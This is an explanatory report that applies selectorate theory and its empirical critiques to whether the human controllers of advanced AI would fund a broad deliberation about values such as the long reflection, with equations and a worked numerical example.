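# Winning-coalition size and whether the controllers of advanced AI would fund broad deliberation about values

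## The question and the basic terms

Selectorate theory is a political science account of how leaders keep power. It holds that leaders who depend on few supporters give them private rewards, while leaders who depend on many supply goods that benefit everyone. The theory is mainly about governments, but the same reasoning covers companies and other organisations in which some people can remove the person at the top.

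Some philosophers have argued that humanity should first get safely through the arrival of very powerful AI systems, and only then decide, in a long and open deliberation, what those systems should ultimately serve. Someone would have to convene and pay for that deliberation. The people best placed to do so are the AI controllers, meaning the person or group whose instructions the most capable AI systems follow. Selectorate theory offers a way to ask how many supporters these controllers would need, and whether keeping those supporters content would ever involve paying for a debate about values.

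### Putting off the hard questions

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want, and the phrase covers problems of very different difficulty. The philosopher William MacAskill distinguished three of them in a September 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. The control problem, in his usage, is getting a system to carry out an instruction as intended, such as cleaning the room without putting the cat in the bin. The second problem is adding up the preferences of a whole society, which economists and elected politicians already attempt. The third, which he called the actual alignment problem, is working out what is right and wrong, and so where society ought to be heading. He worried that people would confuse this with the question of what society wants, and pointed out that a few hundred years ago,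 those who asked "what do we want?" would have meant white men by "we".

His advice on the actual alignment problem was "to punt it", meaning to postpone it deliberately. The first transformative AI systems, those powerful enough to remake economies and shift the balance of power, would have a modest target: they do what their operators ask, the risk of human extinction falls close to zero, and as many futures as possible stay open. Their builders would not have to settle questions such as whether pleasure is the only thing good in itself before turning them on.

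The case for waiting rests on how much could be lost through a mistake. MacAskill's illustration was a pair of theories that hardly differ in practice today: preference utilitarianism, the view that people should satisfy as many preferences as possible, and hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that they should produce the best experiences. At present, what people want mostly coincides with what makes their lives feel better. He thought that once technology removes the usual constraints, the best universe under one theory might be quite different from the best under the other, so a small error in moral theory could forfeit most of the value at stake. Delay seems to lose much less. He estimated that Earth has half a billion years or more left, of which a million years of thought would use up at most 0.2 per cent.

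An obvious shortcut is to tell obedient, very intelligent AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. MacAskill called this reckless, although he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral facts to find. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments while humans make the final judgment, or hand that role to AI gradually over a very long period.

### The long reflection

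MacAskill calls the later deliberation the long reflection. He had already described it in a January 2018 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*). He was looking for a goal that people with conflicting values could all accept. He said that once the risk of extinction is close to zero, humanity could hold off from settling other stars or building civilisation to any one design, and research what is valuable. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. The process should lock in as little as possible, so it would start only from things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world and a greater ability to empathise. If it ended without agreement, different parts of civilisation could pursue different ideals.

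Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, took up the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The forum post *What is existential security* quotes his three-phase strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, a condition in which the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then holds the long reflection, and finally achieves its potential. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord on the purpose of the reflection, which is to reach a final answer about which kind of future would be best. That answer would be the true one if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. Ord allowed that some disputes may persist however much people reason, in which case the aim would be the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

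Proposals for the length of the long reflection vary widely. *Long reflection*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists "centuries (or more)" from Ord, tens of thousands of years from a 2019 research agenda by Hilary Greaves and others, thousands or millions of years from the writer Wei Dai, and a million from MacAskill. MacAskill's figure grew a hundredfold between January and September 2018, which suggests that readers shouldn't rely on any of these estimates.

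Critics object to making humanity safe first and holding the long reflection afterwards. They argue that making humanity safe for good would almost certainly require large and irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and the enhancement of human minds, which are the decisions the reflection is meant to weigh. The entry on the EA Forum credits this objection to Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, and to Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. The order also raises a political problem, because whoever makes humanity safe may hold a great deal of power by the time the reflection starts.

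It is also unclear who would take part. Ord writes of what "we" truly desire, and *Reading List Preview* asks who "we" are. People who join a long debate about ethics may come to think that those who disagree have not reflected enough, and lose sympathy for them. The blog post draws a comparison with the Renaissance, which was the work of a fairly small number of artists and thinkers while most people took no part.

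In this report, broad value deliberation means an organised process in which a large and varied part of humanity considers what advanced AI should ultimately serve. The long reflection would be a very long process of this kind, but a ten-year process would also count if it included enough different people. A seminar of the controllers' favourite philosophers would not count. This distinction matters politically because such a seminar would cost almost nothing and threaten nobody.

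### Who would pay for it

Somebody has to convene a broad deliberation about values, fund it, and refrain from settling the matter by force while it goes on. Only those who control advanced AI, or who can overrule those who do, could do this, and they need it least because they can act on their own idea of a good future immediately. A deliberation would use resources they could spend on something else, delay their plans, and perhaps decide against them. Its benefits would go to everyone, including people who did nothing to keep the controllers in power. Those able to hold the deliberation may therefore gain nothing from it, and a plan that postpones the hard questions may in practice leave them to a few people who never consider them.

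In the Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill thought it "very unlikely" that events would follow the course he recommended. He was most scared of a sudden leap to general AI, which he considered relatively unlikely but possible, because it might put enormous power in very few hands. The preferences of those few could then determine the long-run future. He hoped for persuasion, and said that if the political leaders of the United States, China and Russia came to see the importance of the long reflection, that alone would be very promising. Selectorate theory, by contrast, sets leaders' convictions aside and focuses on what they have to do to keep their position.

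### Leaders, supporters and two kinds of goods

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory and set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later wrote a popular version, *The Dictator's Handbook*. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) is a shorter statement of the theory. It describes every political system by the sizes of two groups instead of using the usual labels of democracy, autocracy and monarchy.

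The larger group, the selectorate, is everyone with a say in who leads, and so everyone who could become a needed supporter. In a modern democracy this is the electorate. In a one-party state it may be the party's members, and under military rule it may be the officers of sufficient rank. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. Its size, in the theory, is the smallest number of supporters that suffices. Electoral rules set that number in a democracy, while in an autocracy the coalition is often a small group of powerful people. The leader is whoever holds office and decides how to spend the resources that come with it. People outside the selectorate are affected by those decisions but have no say in who leads.

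Leaders spend resources on private goods and public goods. A private good is a reward that a leader can give to chosen people and withhold from the rest, such as a state-granted monopoly, a kickback, or access to foreign currency when it is scarce. A public good benefits everyone. The leader cannot exclude anyone from it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the protection of property rights, the rule of law and national security as examples. This report uses "discretionary surplus" to mean the resources that a leader does not need to spend on either kind of good and can use as she likes.

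Real policies mix public and private goods. National defence protects the whole population and also enriches contractors, and how much they gain depends on whether the government invites public bids or gives the work to its friends. The paper also describes farm policy in a number of African countries, drawing on the political scientist Robert Bates. Government boards bought all crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and kept production going with cheap loans, seed and fertiliser. A higher price would have helped every farmer, but subsidies had an advantage for governments because they could choose who got them.

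The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, on the grounds that a politician needs power to achieve anything else in politics. The assumption therefore applies to leaders with idealistic aims as well as to those who want to enrich themselves. An AI controller who sincerely wanted humanity to deliberate would still have to keep control for long enough to arrange it.

### The thousand-dollar example

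A simple arithmetic example in the 2002 paper illustrates the central idea. A leader has $1,000 and can either spend it all on a public good worth $20 to every person in the society or divide it among the members of the winning coalition.

Suppose a leader can either divide $1,000 among her supporters or spend it on a public good worth $20 to each of them. If she needs ten supporters, each can have $100 in cash, so all ten prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, each would get only $10, so they all prefer the public good. The two options are equal at fifty supporters. Her supporters' preference changes only because the number she needs changes, since her character, the money and the supporters' tastes are the same in each case.

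The example also shows how little everyone else's interests affect the leader's choice. In a society of a million people, the public good would cost $1,000 and be worth $20 million in total, but the leader with ten supporters would still do better to hand out the cash. This is because the other 999,990 people have no means of removing her, and it doesn't require anyone to be cruel or ignorant.

The example is much simplified. Every supporter has the same tastes and the same weight, and the leader buys either one good or the other, whereas the formal model allows her any mixture and gives her a rival who makes counter-offers. But the example still makes the doubt about deliberation more precise. If the public good is a worldwide debate about values, controllers who answer to ten people have a reason to skip it even if all ten would quite like it.

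Whether the controllers would fund a deliberation depends largely on how many supporters they need once machines can do the work of officials and soldiers, and on how much those supporters value the deliberation. If each of the ten supporters thought the debate worth $150, they would choose it over $100 in cash. The decision also depends on what sort of public good a deliberation is, because a leader has an extra reason to withhold public goods that help opponents organise, such as press freedom.

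Very little writing applies selectorate theory to AI. The theory appears in online discussion as a brief prediction that AI will let rulers depend on fewer people and that politics will then favour a smaller group. Proponents of the long reflection have said more about its purpose and length than about its politics, and MacAskill remarked in both 2018 interviews that the practical set-up still needed a great deal of work. An argument about whether AI controllers would fund a broad deliberation therefore has to draw on separate literatures, including political scientists' models and tests, the philosophy of the long reflection, and research on how AI companies govern themselves. Each connection between these literatures needs checking, because a company's board differs from a junta, and funding a debate about ultimate values differs from funding a road or an army, in ways that may matter.

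## How the selectorate model links coalition size to public goods

The thousand-dollar example has no rival in it, so the leader could keep the whole $1,000 because nobody could punish her for it. The formal model in the 2002 paper adds a challenger who wants her job, so how much she has to spend depends on what he can offer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the leader "she" and the challenger "he" throughout.

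### One round of the game

The model is a game with endless rounds. At the start of each round, the leader has a budget, R. She picks a coalition of W supporters from the selectorate and announces two amounts: x, the quantity of public goods for everyone, and g, the private reward for each supporter. A unit of public goods costs p, however many people enjoy it. Raising g by one unit costs W, because every supporter gets the extra unit. Her total spending is therefore px + Wg, and the rest of R is her discretionary surplus.

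The challenger sees this offer, then names his own coalition and says how he would divide the same budget. Every member of the selectorate chooses between the two offers at the same time. To remove the leader, the challenger has to leave her with fewer than W of her own supporters and gather at least W people behind himself. Some parliaments have a similar rule, under which members can dismiss a government only by agreeing on its replacement. The winner carries out his or her offer, the loser leaves the game, and a new challenger appears in the next round.

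The leader does best with a coalition of exactly W people. With fewer, she could lose office even if no supporter deserted her. Each extra supporter would need a private reward but would make her no safer unless she roughly doubled the coalition, which would cost more than it saved.

The leader's coalition has no spare members, so a challenger needs to win over only one of her supporters. He can fill the rest of his coalition with people outside hers, who get no private rewards and have little to lose. The outcome therefore depends on whether the leader can keep her least attached supporter, and an offer good enough to keep that person will also keep the others.

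### Why supporters stay loyal

In the current round the challenger can always outbid the leader, because he can promise to spend the entire budget while she wants to keep part of it. But his supporters cannot count on a place in his coalition in later rounds. Every member of the selectorate has some personal attachment to each possible leader, called affinity, which may come from friendship or shared ideology. Everyone knows members' affinity for the current leader, but nobody knows their affinity for the challenger until he is in office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the W people who like him best and drops everyone else, even those who helped put him in power.

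He can't bind himself to do otherwise. The paper looks for what game theorists call a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which people act on the present situation and never on past favours or grudges. Since the challenger's favourites could be anyone, each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of a lasting place in his coalition. If he needs ten supporters out of a selectorate of a million, a defector's chance is one in 100,000. If he needs ten out of twenty, it is one in two. (One sentence in the paper calls W/S the risk of exclusion, but the formulas make it the chance of inclusion. The risk is 1 − W/S.)

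The loyalty norm is the paper's term for the resulting reluctance to defect. Despite the name, supporters stay because the leader has already chosen them and the challenger hasn't, not out of gratitude or duty. Their loyalty also depends on how much they would lose if dropped. They would lose nearly everything when rewards are mostly private, but less when rewards are mostly public, because they would still have public goods such as roads and courts.

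In the basic model, a new leader learns everybody's attachments at once. In reality this takes years, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect a new autocrat's coalition to be nervous at first and to grow steadier as members become surer of their places. In a 2022 Harvard Growth Lab talk, *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, Bueno de Mesquita added that supporters who have survived several reshuffles expect to survive the next one. The leader can therefore spend less to keep them, and her spending on them falls the longer she stays in office.

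### The two conditions

Two equations determine what the leader does. Write v(m, W) for the benefit a supporter gets in one round when a leader spends m in the best possible way on a coalition of size W. Write u(m, W) for the benefit that the same spending brings to someone outside the coalition, who gets only the public goods. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures patience: a reward one round away counts for δ times as much as the same reward today. If affinities are too small to affect the sums, the survival condition is:

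v(m, W) / (1 − δ) = v(R, W) + [δ / (1 − δ)] × [(W/S) × v(m, W) + (1 − W/S) × u(m, W)]

The left side is the value of staying with the leader, which is the same benefit in every round forever. The right side is the value of defecting to a challenger who spends the whole budget R in the first round. After that he spends only m, like any established leader, and the defector is in his coalition with probability W/S. The leader matches the challenger's best offer by spending the smallest m that makes the two sides equal. In equilibrium she always survives, although the threat of removal is the only reason she spends anything.

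Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, rearrange this condition for the case where the benefits of public and private goods simply add up. In their version, the leader's offer can be worse than the challenger's in the current round by this amount:

[δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − W/S) × (the benefit of one supporter's private reward)

Public goods do not appear in the expression because a defector would enjoy them under either leader. Only private rewards give the leader an advantage over her rival, so a leader who supplied only public goods would have no advantage, however much her supporters liked them.

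The other equation, the spending condition, fixes the mix:

Vx / p = Vg / W

Here Vx is what a supporter gains from one more unit of public goods, and Vg is what a supporter gains from one more unit of private reward. The condition means that the last unit of money benefits a supporter equally whether the leader spends it on public goods or private rewards. If spending it on private rewards benefited supporters more, the leader could shift some money to them and buy the same loyalty for less. W acts as the price of private rewards, so a bigger coalition makes them more expensive, while the price of public goods stays at p.

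### What changes the leader's spending

When W rises, the leader spends more in total and puts a larger share of it into public goods. The share rises for the same reason as in the thousand-dollar example. The total rises because coalition members have less reason to stay loyal. A defector is more likely to get a place in the new leader's coalition, and he loses less if he doesn't.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the shift from private to public goods with Gary Cox's history of electoral reform in nineteenth-century Britain. At the start of the century, some districts had only a handful of voters, and much of the House of Commons' business was private bills, which individual members proposed for particular constituents. Reform then created large and roughly equal districts. Members now had too many voters to reward one by one, so bribery and private bills declined and public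 policy proposed by the government replaced them.

When the selectorate (S) grows and the winning coalition (W) stays the same size, the leader spends less. A challenger has more people to choose from, so defecting is riskier for coalition members and the leader can pay them less to stay loyal. Rigged elections that give everyone a vote but keep the real coalition tiny are therefore very good for a leader, because they make every insider easy to replace.

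The leader also spends less when her supporters are patient, because they care more about later rounds, where she has the advantage. The paper contrasts this with much of the literature on cooperation, in which patience helps people reach better outcomes. The leader spends more when the budget is larger, because the challenger can offer more and she has to match it.

These results hold when W is no more than about half the selectorate. Above that, the leader can survive more easily by stopping the challenger from assembling W supporters, which takes only S − W + 1 people. If a hundred people have a say and a challenger needs eighty of them, twenty-one loyal supporters keep the leader safe. Raising W further makes her coalition smaller and reverses the results, so she spends less overall and a smaller share of it on public goods. A rule that only a large supermajority can replace the controllers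 of advanced AI would therefore reduce the number of people they have to please, even though it sounds inclusive.

### What the model assumes

As in the thousand-dollar example, supporters have the same tastes and weight, and they share private rewards equally. Leaders want first to hold office, and then to keep whatever money is left over. The budget is fixed, so public goods don't make the country richer. A challenger appears in every round and could spend all of R if he won.

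The model's results depend on some of these assumptions more than others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a challenger can topple the leader without assembling W people of his own, the leader may recruit more supporters than she needs, but the results change little. Strong affinities change them far more. If enough people are devoted to the leader for her own sake, she can keep office without supplying any public or private goods. The assumption that there is always a challenger matters just as much, because without one the leader has no reason to spend anything.

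The 2002 paper reports data on many countries that support the model's predictions about how governments behave. However, Clarke and Stone (2008) argue in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the statistical technique used in the theory's main tests biases the results.

### A worked example

The paper's two conditions give the direction of each change but not its size. Calculating the size requires choosing a formula for supporters' tastes and some numbers. The following example, which is not from the paper, applies the two conditions to a simple case.

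Let a supporter's benefit be √x + √g, so each extra unit of either good is worth less than the one before. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the same square roots in their later model but write g for public goods and z for private ones. Let the price of public goods, p, be 100, the budget, R, be 1,000, the selectorate, S, be a million people, and the discount factor, δ, be one half, with negligible affinities.

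The mix comes first. One more unit of x is worth 1/(2√x) to a supporter, and one more unit of g is worth 1/(2√g), so the spending condition becomes:

1 / (2p√x) = 1 / (2W√g), and therefore W√g = p√x

Squaring both sides gives W²g = p²x, and dividing by W gives Wg = (p/W) × px. Private spending is thus p/W times public spending. The public share of spending, written s, is:

s = W / (W + p)

To find total spending, put this mix back into the benefit formula. A supporter's benefit is then √(m × (1/p + 1/W)), and an outsider's is s times as much. With δ at one half, 1/(1 − δ) equals 2 and δ/(1 − δ) equals 1. As long as W/S is close to zero, the survival condition reduces to:

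2 × v(m, W) = v(R, W) + s × v(m, W)

Both v(m, W) and v(R, W) contain the same factor √(1/p + 1/W), which cancels. That leaves (2 − s) × √m = √R, and so:

m / R = 1 / (2 − s)²

For a coalition of a hundred, s is one half, and the leader spends 1/(1.5)² of the budget, or about 44 per cent. The table shows the results for four coalition sizes, using a budget of 1,000.

| Supporters needed (W) | Spent on public goods | Spent on private rewards | Private reward per supporter | Leader's surplus |
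|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 250 | 250 | 747.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 249 | 25 | 726 |
| 100 | 222 | 222 | 2.2 | 556 |
| 1,000 | 764 | 76 | 0.08 | 160 |

The row for ten supporters shows how loyalty works. The challenger offers to spend all 1,000, which would be worth 10.49 to a supporter in the first round, while the leader's offer is worth only 5.49 a round. But after the first round a defector will almost certainly get only public goods, worth 0.50 a round. With δ at one half, all later rounds together count for as much as the present one. Staying is therefore worth 5.49 + 5.49 and defecting is worth 10.49 + 0.50. Both come to about 11, so the leader keeps her job with an offer a little over half as good as the challenger's.

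Going from one supporter to ten multiplies spending on public goods by ten, but only to 2.5 per cent of the budget. Most of the change comes between ten and a thousand supporters. The two kinds of spending are equal at a hundred supporters because the public good costs 100. If it cost 10,000, the leader would need ten thousand supporters before she divided her spending equally.

The size of the selectorate matters too. Suppose the leader needs ten supporters out of twenty, as in a small committee, instead of ten out of a million. A defector now has an even chance of a lasting place in the challenger's coalition, so the leader has to pay more to keep her supporters, and her surplus falls from 73 per cent of the budget to 53. Nearly all the extra money goes on private rewards for those ten supporters, which rise to 43 per cent, while public goods, which also benefit everyone else, reach only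 4.3 per cent.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. If δ is 0.9 rather than 0.5, the leader with a thousand supporters keeps about 70 per cent of the budget rather than 16. Public goods still make up 91 per cent of her spending, because patience changes how much she spends but not how she divides it.

How much supporters value the public good can matter as much as how many supporters there are. Suppose everyone in the selectorate cares ten times as much about the public good, so that the benefit is 10√x + √g. In the formula for the mix, this has the same effect as multiplying W by 100, the square of ten. A leader with ten supporters would then spend 76 per cent of the budget on public goods, as the leader with a thousand does in the table. The squaring comes from the square roots in the benefit function, but a stronger taste for the public good can offset a small coalition with other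 benefit functions too. In the thousand-dollar example, ten supporters who each valued the debate at $150 would have chosen it over the cash.

The budget's size has no effect on the percentages in this example. If the economy became a hundred times richer, the leader with ten supporters would spend a hundred times as much on public goods, which would still be 2.5 per cent of her budget. If that amount could cover a deliberation, and her supporters wanted one more than other public goods, funding it would be less of a problem than the table suggests.

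### The money left over

In the table, the leader with ten supporters spends a quarter of the budget on them and keeps almost three quarters for herself. She can pay them so little because they are easy to replace. People sometimes summarise selectorate theory by saying that leaders with small coalitions spend the budget on their cronies, which leaves out the larger share that this leader keeps.

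The model does not determine what she does with that money. Her payoff is the value of holding office plus whatever she has left, however she spends it. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita said that a leader might spend it on pet projects or civic-minded ones, or might prefer to keep it in a Swiss bank account. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that a leader with a reserve can survive a crisis by making emergency payments to her supporters, so giving everything away would carry some political risk.

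The leader with ten supporters has a surplus of 726, nearly as much as the 764 that the leader with a thousand supporters spends on public goods. She could fund a broad deliberation about values on a similar scale, and her supporters would have no reason to stop her as long as she kept paying them and the deliberation didn't threaten her hold on office. But nobody could make her fund it. The supply of public goods depends mostly on the leader's own wishes when the coalition is small, and mostly on what supporters want when it is large.

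Two historical cases suggest how widely those wishes vary. *Political Virtue and Economic Leadership* compares Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore with Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who both consolidated political authority. The Philippines had gold, a relatively well-educated population and good infrastructure for the time, and under Marcos it became one of the largest recipients of World Bank assistance. But it fell far behind Singapore, whose income per head became the second highest in the region, after Japan's. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two men may have depended on coalitions of different sizes.

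The economist Mancur Olson was less hopeful about how rulers use their surplus. He argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that autocrats burden their societies less by building palaces and pyramids than by pursuing military power, international prestige and more territory.

### Olson's landlord motive

Olson also gave a reason for rulers to supply public goods that doesn't depend on pleasing supporters. He compared a roving bandit with one who settles down and takes his plunder as regular taxes. The settled bandit has what Olson called an encompassing interest in his territory, because he collects more when people there produce more. He therefore gains by keeping the peace and providing other public goods that raise production.

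How much an autocrat spends on public goods depends on his share of the gains. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will spend until the last dollar adds only three dollars to that income, since his third then just covers his cost. He will refuse a project that returns two dollars for each dollar spent, although the country would gain. A ruling majority serves its country better because its members also earn income there. They lose wages and profits as well as tax revenue when the economy suffers, so they tax less heavily than an autocrat would.

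Olson later formalized the argument with Martin McGuire. As Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out, both theories predict that more inclusive government brings more public goods and less taking by the rulers. McGuire and Olson derive this result from what is best for a ruling group that nobody is trying to replace. The selectorate model instead derives it from the leader's contest with a challenger, which makes it possible to work out how much the leader can keep.

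The two accounts also differ on whose patience matters. Olson thought a ruler's patience was good for everyone else, because a ruler who expects to be gone within a year will seize whatever he can. In the selectorate model, the leader can give supporters less when they are more patient.

The 2002 model fixes the leader's budget, so it leaves out Olson's motive for providing public goods, which is that they raise the output a ruler can tax. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add this motive by letting public goods increase output and tax revenue. A road or a school then recovers part of its cost, so even a ruler with very few supporters has some reason to build it. It is hard to see how a debate about humanity's ultimate values would raise taxable output in the same way, so Olson's settled bandit, who would repair the roads and keep the peace, would have no financial reason to fund it.

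## How well the theory has survived testing

Political scientists have tested selectorate theory mostly by comparing countries. They score each country on the size of its winning coalition, and higher scores usually go with better schools, longer lives and less corruption. Researchers disagree about whether coalition size is the cause, because countries with large coalitions also tend to be democratic and rich.

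### Scoring a country's coalition

In most countries nobody can count the winning coalition directly. In *The Logic of Political Survival*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated its size from political institutions, relying mainly on Polity IV, a data set that rates how countries choose and constrain their rulers. A country earned one point if the military did not rule it, and another if its chief executive did not owe the job to inheritance, appointment or a rigged election. It earned a third if people outside a ruling family could get the job, and a fourth if lasting political groups regularly competed for influence. W was the total divided by four. S depended on the legislature and was lowest for countries that had none and highest for those that elected one.

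W could therefore take only five values and S only three. Clarke and Stone note that the book's authors called these measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to show the general tendencies of politics. The W score also doesn't count the people in a coalition, so a junta of eight officers would get the same score as a junta of eighty if their institutions were alike.

The book compares these scores with taxes, government spending, economic growth, theft by rulers, civil liberties, peace, health, education and trade, as well as private rewards such as corruption and black markets. Some of the reported effects were very large. The book estimates that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest.

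W seemed to be just another measure of democracy. Its correlation with standard democracy scores is about 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two always move together. To address this, the book tried to compare equally democratic countries with coalitions of different sizes. It reported that coalition size still mattered and explained outcomes better than democracy did.

### The statistical error

Clarke and Stone showed in 2008 that this comparison was flawed. The usual method is to put W and the democracy score into the same equation. When the two rise and fall together, nobody can tell which one caused a change in an outcome such as literacy, so the estimate of each one's effect comes only from the cases in which they differ.

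The book instead starts by predicting each country's democracy score from its W and S. It then puts only the remainder into the main equation, meaning how much more or less democratic the country was than predicted. That remainder has no correlation with W, so the equation attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common. The estimate for W is exactly the same as if democracy had been left out. The book treats income per head the same way.

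Each control variable adds an error to the estimate for W equal to the control's rise per unit of W multiplied by the control's own effect on the outcome. In the equation for national savings, the democracy score rises by 1.01 per unit of W, and each unit of democracy lowers savings by 7.74, which lowers the estimate for W by 7.8. The logarithm of income rises by 3.69 per unit of W, and each unit of log income raises savings by 6.24, which raises the estimate by 23.0. The net error is 15.2, which is the difference between the corrected estimate of −2.6 and the published 12.6.

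The table gives some of the estimated effects of going from the smallest coalition to the largest.

| Outcome | As published | After Clarke and Stone's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending, as a share of national income | up 2.3 points | down 4.5 points |
| Savings, as a share of national income | up 12.6 points | down 2.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Illiteracy from age fifteen | down 20 to 40 per cent | about a third as large |
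| Life expectancy | up 13.5 years | less than a quarter as large |

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 results from the book's main empirical chapters. In 28 of them, coalition size no longer had a statistically significant effect, and in another 5 it had a significant effect in the opposite direction. The other 37 held up, though most were weaker. A few became stronger, including the results for trade, investment, the number of doctors and measles immunisation. But the results that failed included those the book's authors considered most important, on government spending, economic growth and core political goods such as civil liberties.

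Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, drawn from G. Bingham Powell's work on elections. It produced 10 significant results against the theory, 17 insignificant ones and 2 in its favour. But Powell compared established democracies, so this check has little bearing on rulers with few supporters. They acknowledged that the theory might be right and the data flawed.

Their corrected figures may also understate the effect of coalition size. If large coalitions make a country richer, as the theory holds, then comparing only countries with equal incomes leaves out any benefit that comes through greater wealth. The book's method is still flawed, because it didn't hold income and democracy constant as the book said it did.

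Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepting the criticism of their method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests without the faulty step, controlling for the elements of democracy that W does not already include. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the differences between countries than the remaining elements of democracy did.

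The two sides were partly answering different questions. Clarke and Stone asked what coalition size adds once a country's whole democracy score is known, while Morrow and colleagues asked whether coalition size is the part of democracy that matters. If it is, making AI controllers answer to more people should push them towards public goods even in an organisation that has no elections or free press. If the benefits come from the rest of democracy, a bigger board might change very little. Countries are poor evidence on this point because large coalitions and the rest of democracy nearly always occur together.

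### Trouble with autocracies

The theory's account of small coalitions depends on the loyalty norm, the claim that supporters who are easy to replace are more loyal. If that claim is right, leaders with a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S) should last longer in office. Ryan Kennedy's 2009 critique examined the evidence on how W and W/S relate to leaders' survival. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) cites Kennedy on the difficulty of measuring the theory's key concepts.

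In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson called the theory a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule and set out three problems with applying it to autocracies. First, many autocracies have no formal rules for replacing a leader, or ignore the ones they have, so it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the winning coalition. Second, the published measures of both groups are flawed, which casts doubt on the book's claims about how long rulers survive. Third, the model's assumptions are so restrictive that they make the idea of a selectorate less useful than it was in earlier work.

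The earlier work they had in mind includes Susan Shirk's 1993 study of economic reform in China, from which the theorists took the term "selectorate". Shirk paid close attention to what members of the selectorate wanted. In the formal model they all want the same things, so it makes no difference which of them the leader chooses.

Hanson and Gallagher's 2012 paper compares six regimes to show why this matters: China under Mao and after 1978, Vietnam since 1986, Taiwan from 1949, North Korea, and South Korea from 1961. North Korea fits the theory's predictions best. Its rulers relied on relatives, party officials and generals, protected those elites' living standards, and presided over famine. South Korea and Taiwan were also repressive for decades and, in Hanson and Gallagher's judgement, had coalitions no larger than their communist rivals'. But both governments invested in public education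 and health care, and their economies grew rapidly with relatively small increases in inequality.

Hanson and Gallagher attribute the difference to who was in the coalition. The governments of South Korea and Taiwan needed private business as well as officials and soldiers, and their export-led growth strategy required them to spread benefits more widely. China's reformers made a similar change after Mao. The Communist Party's top body, the Politburo Standing Committee, grew only from seven members to nine, in 2002. But the reformers brought more provincial officials who gained from reform into the Central Committee, and they judged local officials by economic growth and foreign investment. Vietnam's leaders divided provinces in a way that gave reformers a larger share of Central Committee seats.

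People with no say in who led them received benefits too. Chinese state companies laid off more than 30 million workers between 1997 and 2001. The government expanded minimum-income payments, unemployment insurance and pensions, and it often paid strikers their back wages while arresting their leaders. A ruler in the original model would have had no reason to spend this money.

These cases are only limited evidence against the theory. Hanson and Gallagher acknowledged that they judged the coalitions to be similar in size without measuring them. In the formal model, leaders with few supporters can also be generous if those supporters care enough about public goods, as the worked example showed. The more serious gap is that the theory does not explain where such preferences come from. If AI controllers depended on ten people, those people's preferences might matter more than whether there were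 ten or thirty of them.

Olson's argument about settled bandits would also explain much of the East Asian record. Schools, clinics and stable prices made these countries more productive, and their rulers badly wanted that productivity when hostile neighbours threatened them. That motive would not extend to a deliberation about values, so South Korea's schools are weak evidence that a small group of AI controllers would pay for one.

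### Revisions to the formal argument

Other critics have challenged the model itself. In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) built simpler models that kept the theory's core assumptions but dropped some modelling choices they considered unjustified. These models no longer predicted that leaders of more inclusive regimes rely on public goods. Such leaders might instead be more likely to provide club goods, which everyone in a group can share but outsiders cannot.

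Arena and Nicoletti still think that coalition size matters, but their account changes who benefits when the coalition grows. A leader who needs a million supporters may look for something that serves all of them without caring about anyone else. If Arena and Nicoletti are right, AI controllers who came to depend on the citizens of one country might pay for a deliberation about values that only those citizens could join.

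Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, questions the assumption that supporters are safe once a leader has chosen them. Stalin, Mao, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein all purged people close to them, so their supporters had reason to fear staying as well as defecting. Zeilberger therefore compared the original model with one in which a supporter's future is equally uncertain under either leader. In the second model, the leader has no advantage over her rival and has to match his best offer.

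The effect is large in Zeilberger's numerical example, in which public goods also raise tax revenue and the leader needs 300 supporters out of a selectorate of 10,000. When supporters feel secure, the leader provides 352 units of public goods and keeps a surplus of about 20,800, a fifth of her revenue. When they are equally unsure of both leaders, she provides 602 units and keeps no surplus. The difference shrinks as the coalition grows. (The paper gives the tax rate as 0.5 and the discount factor as 0.55, but the results fit only if those values are swapped.)

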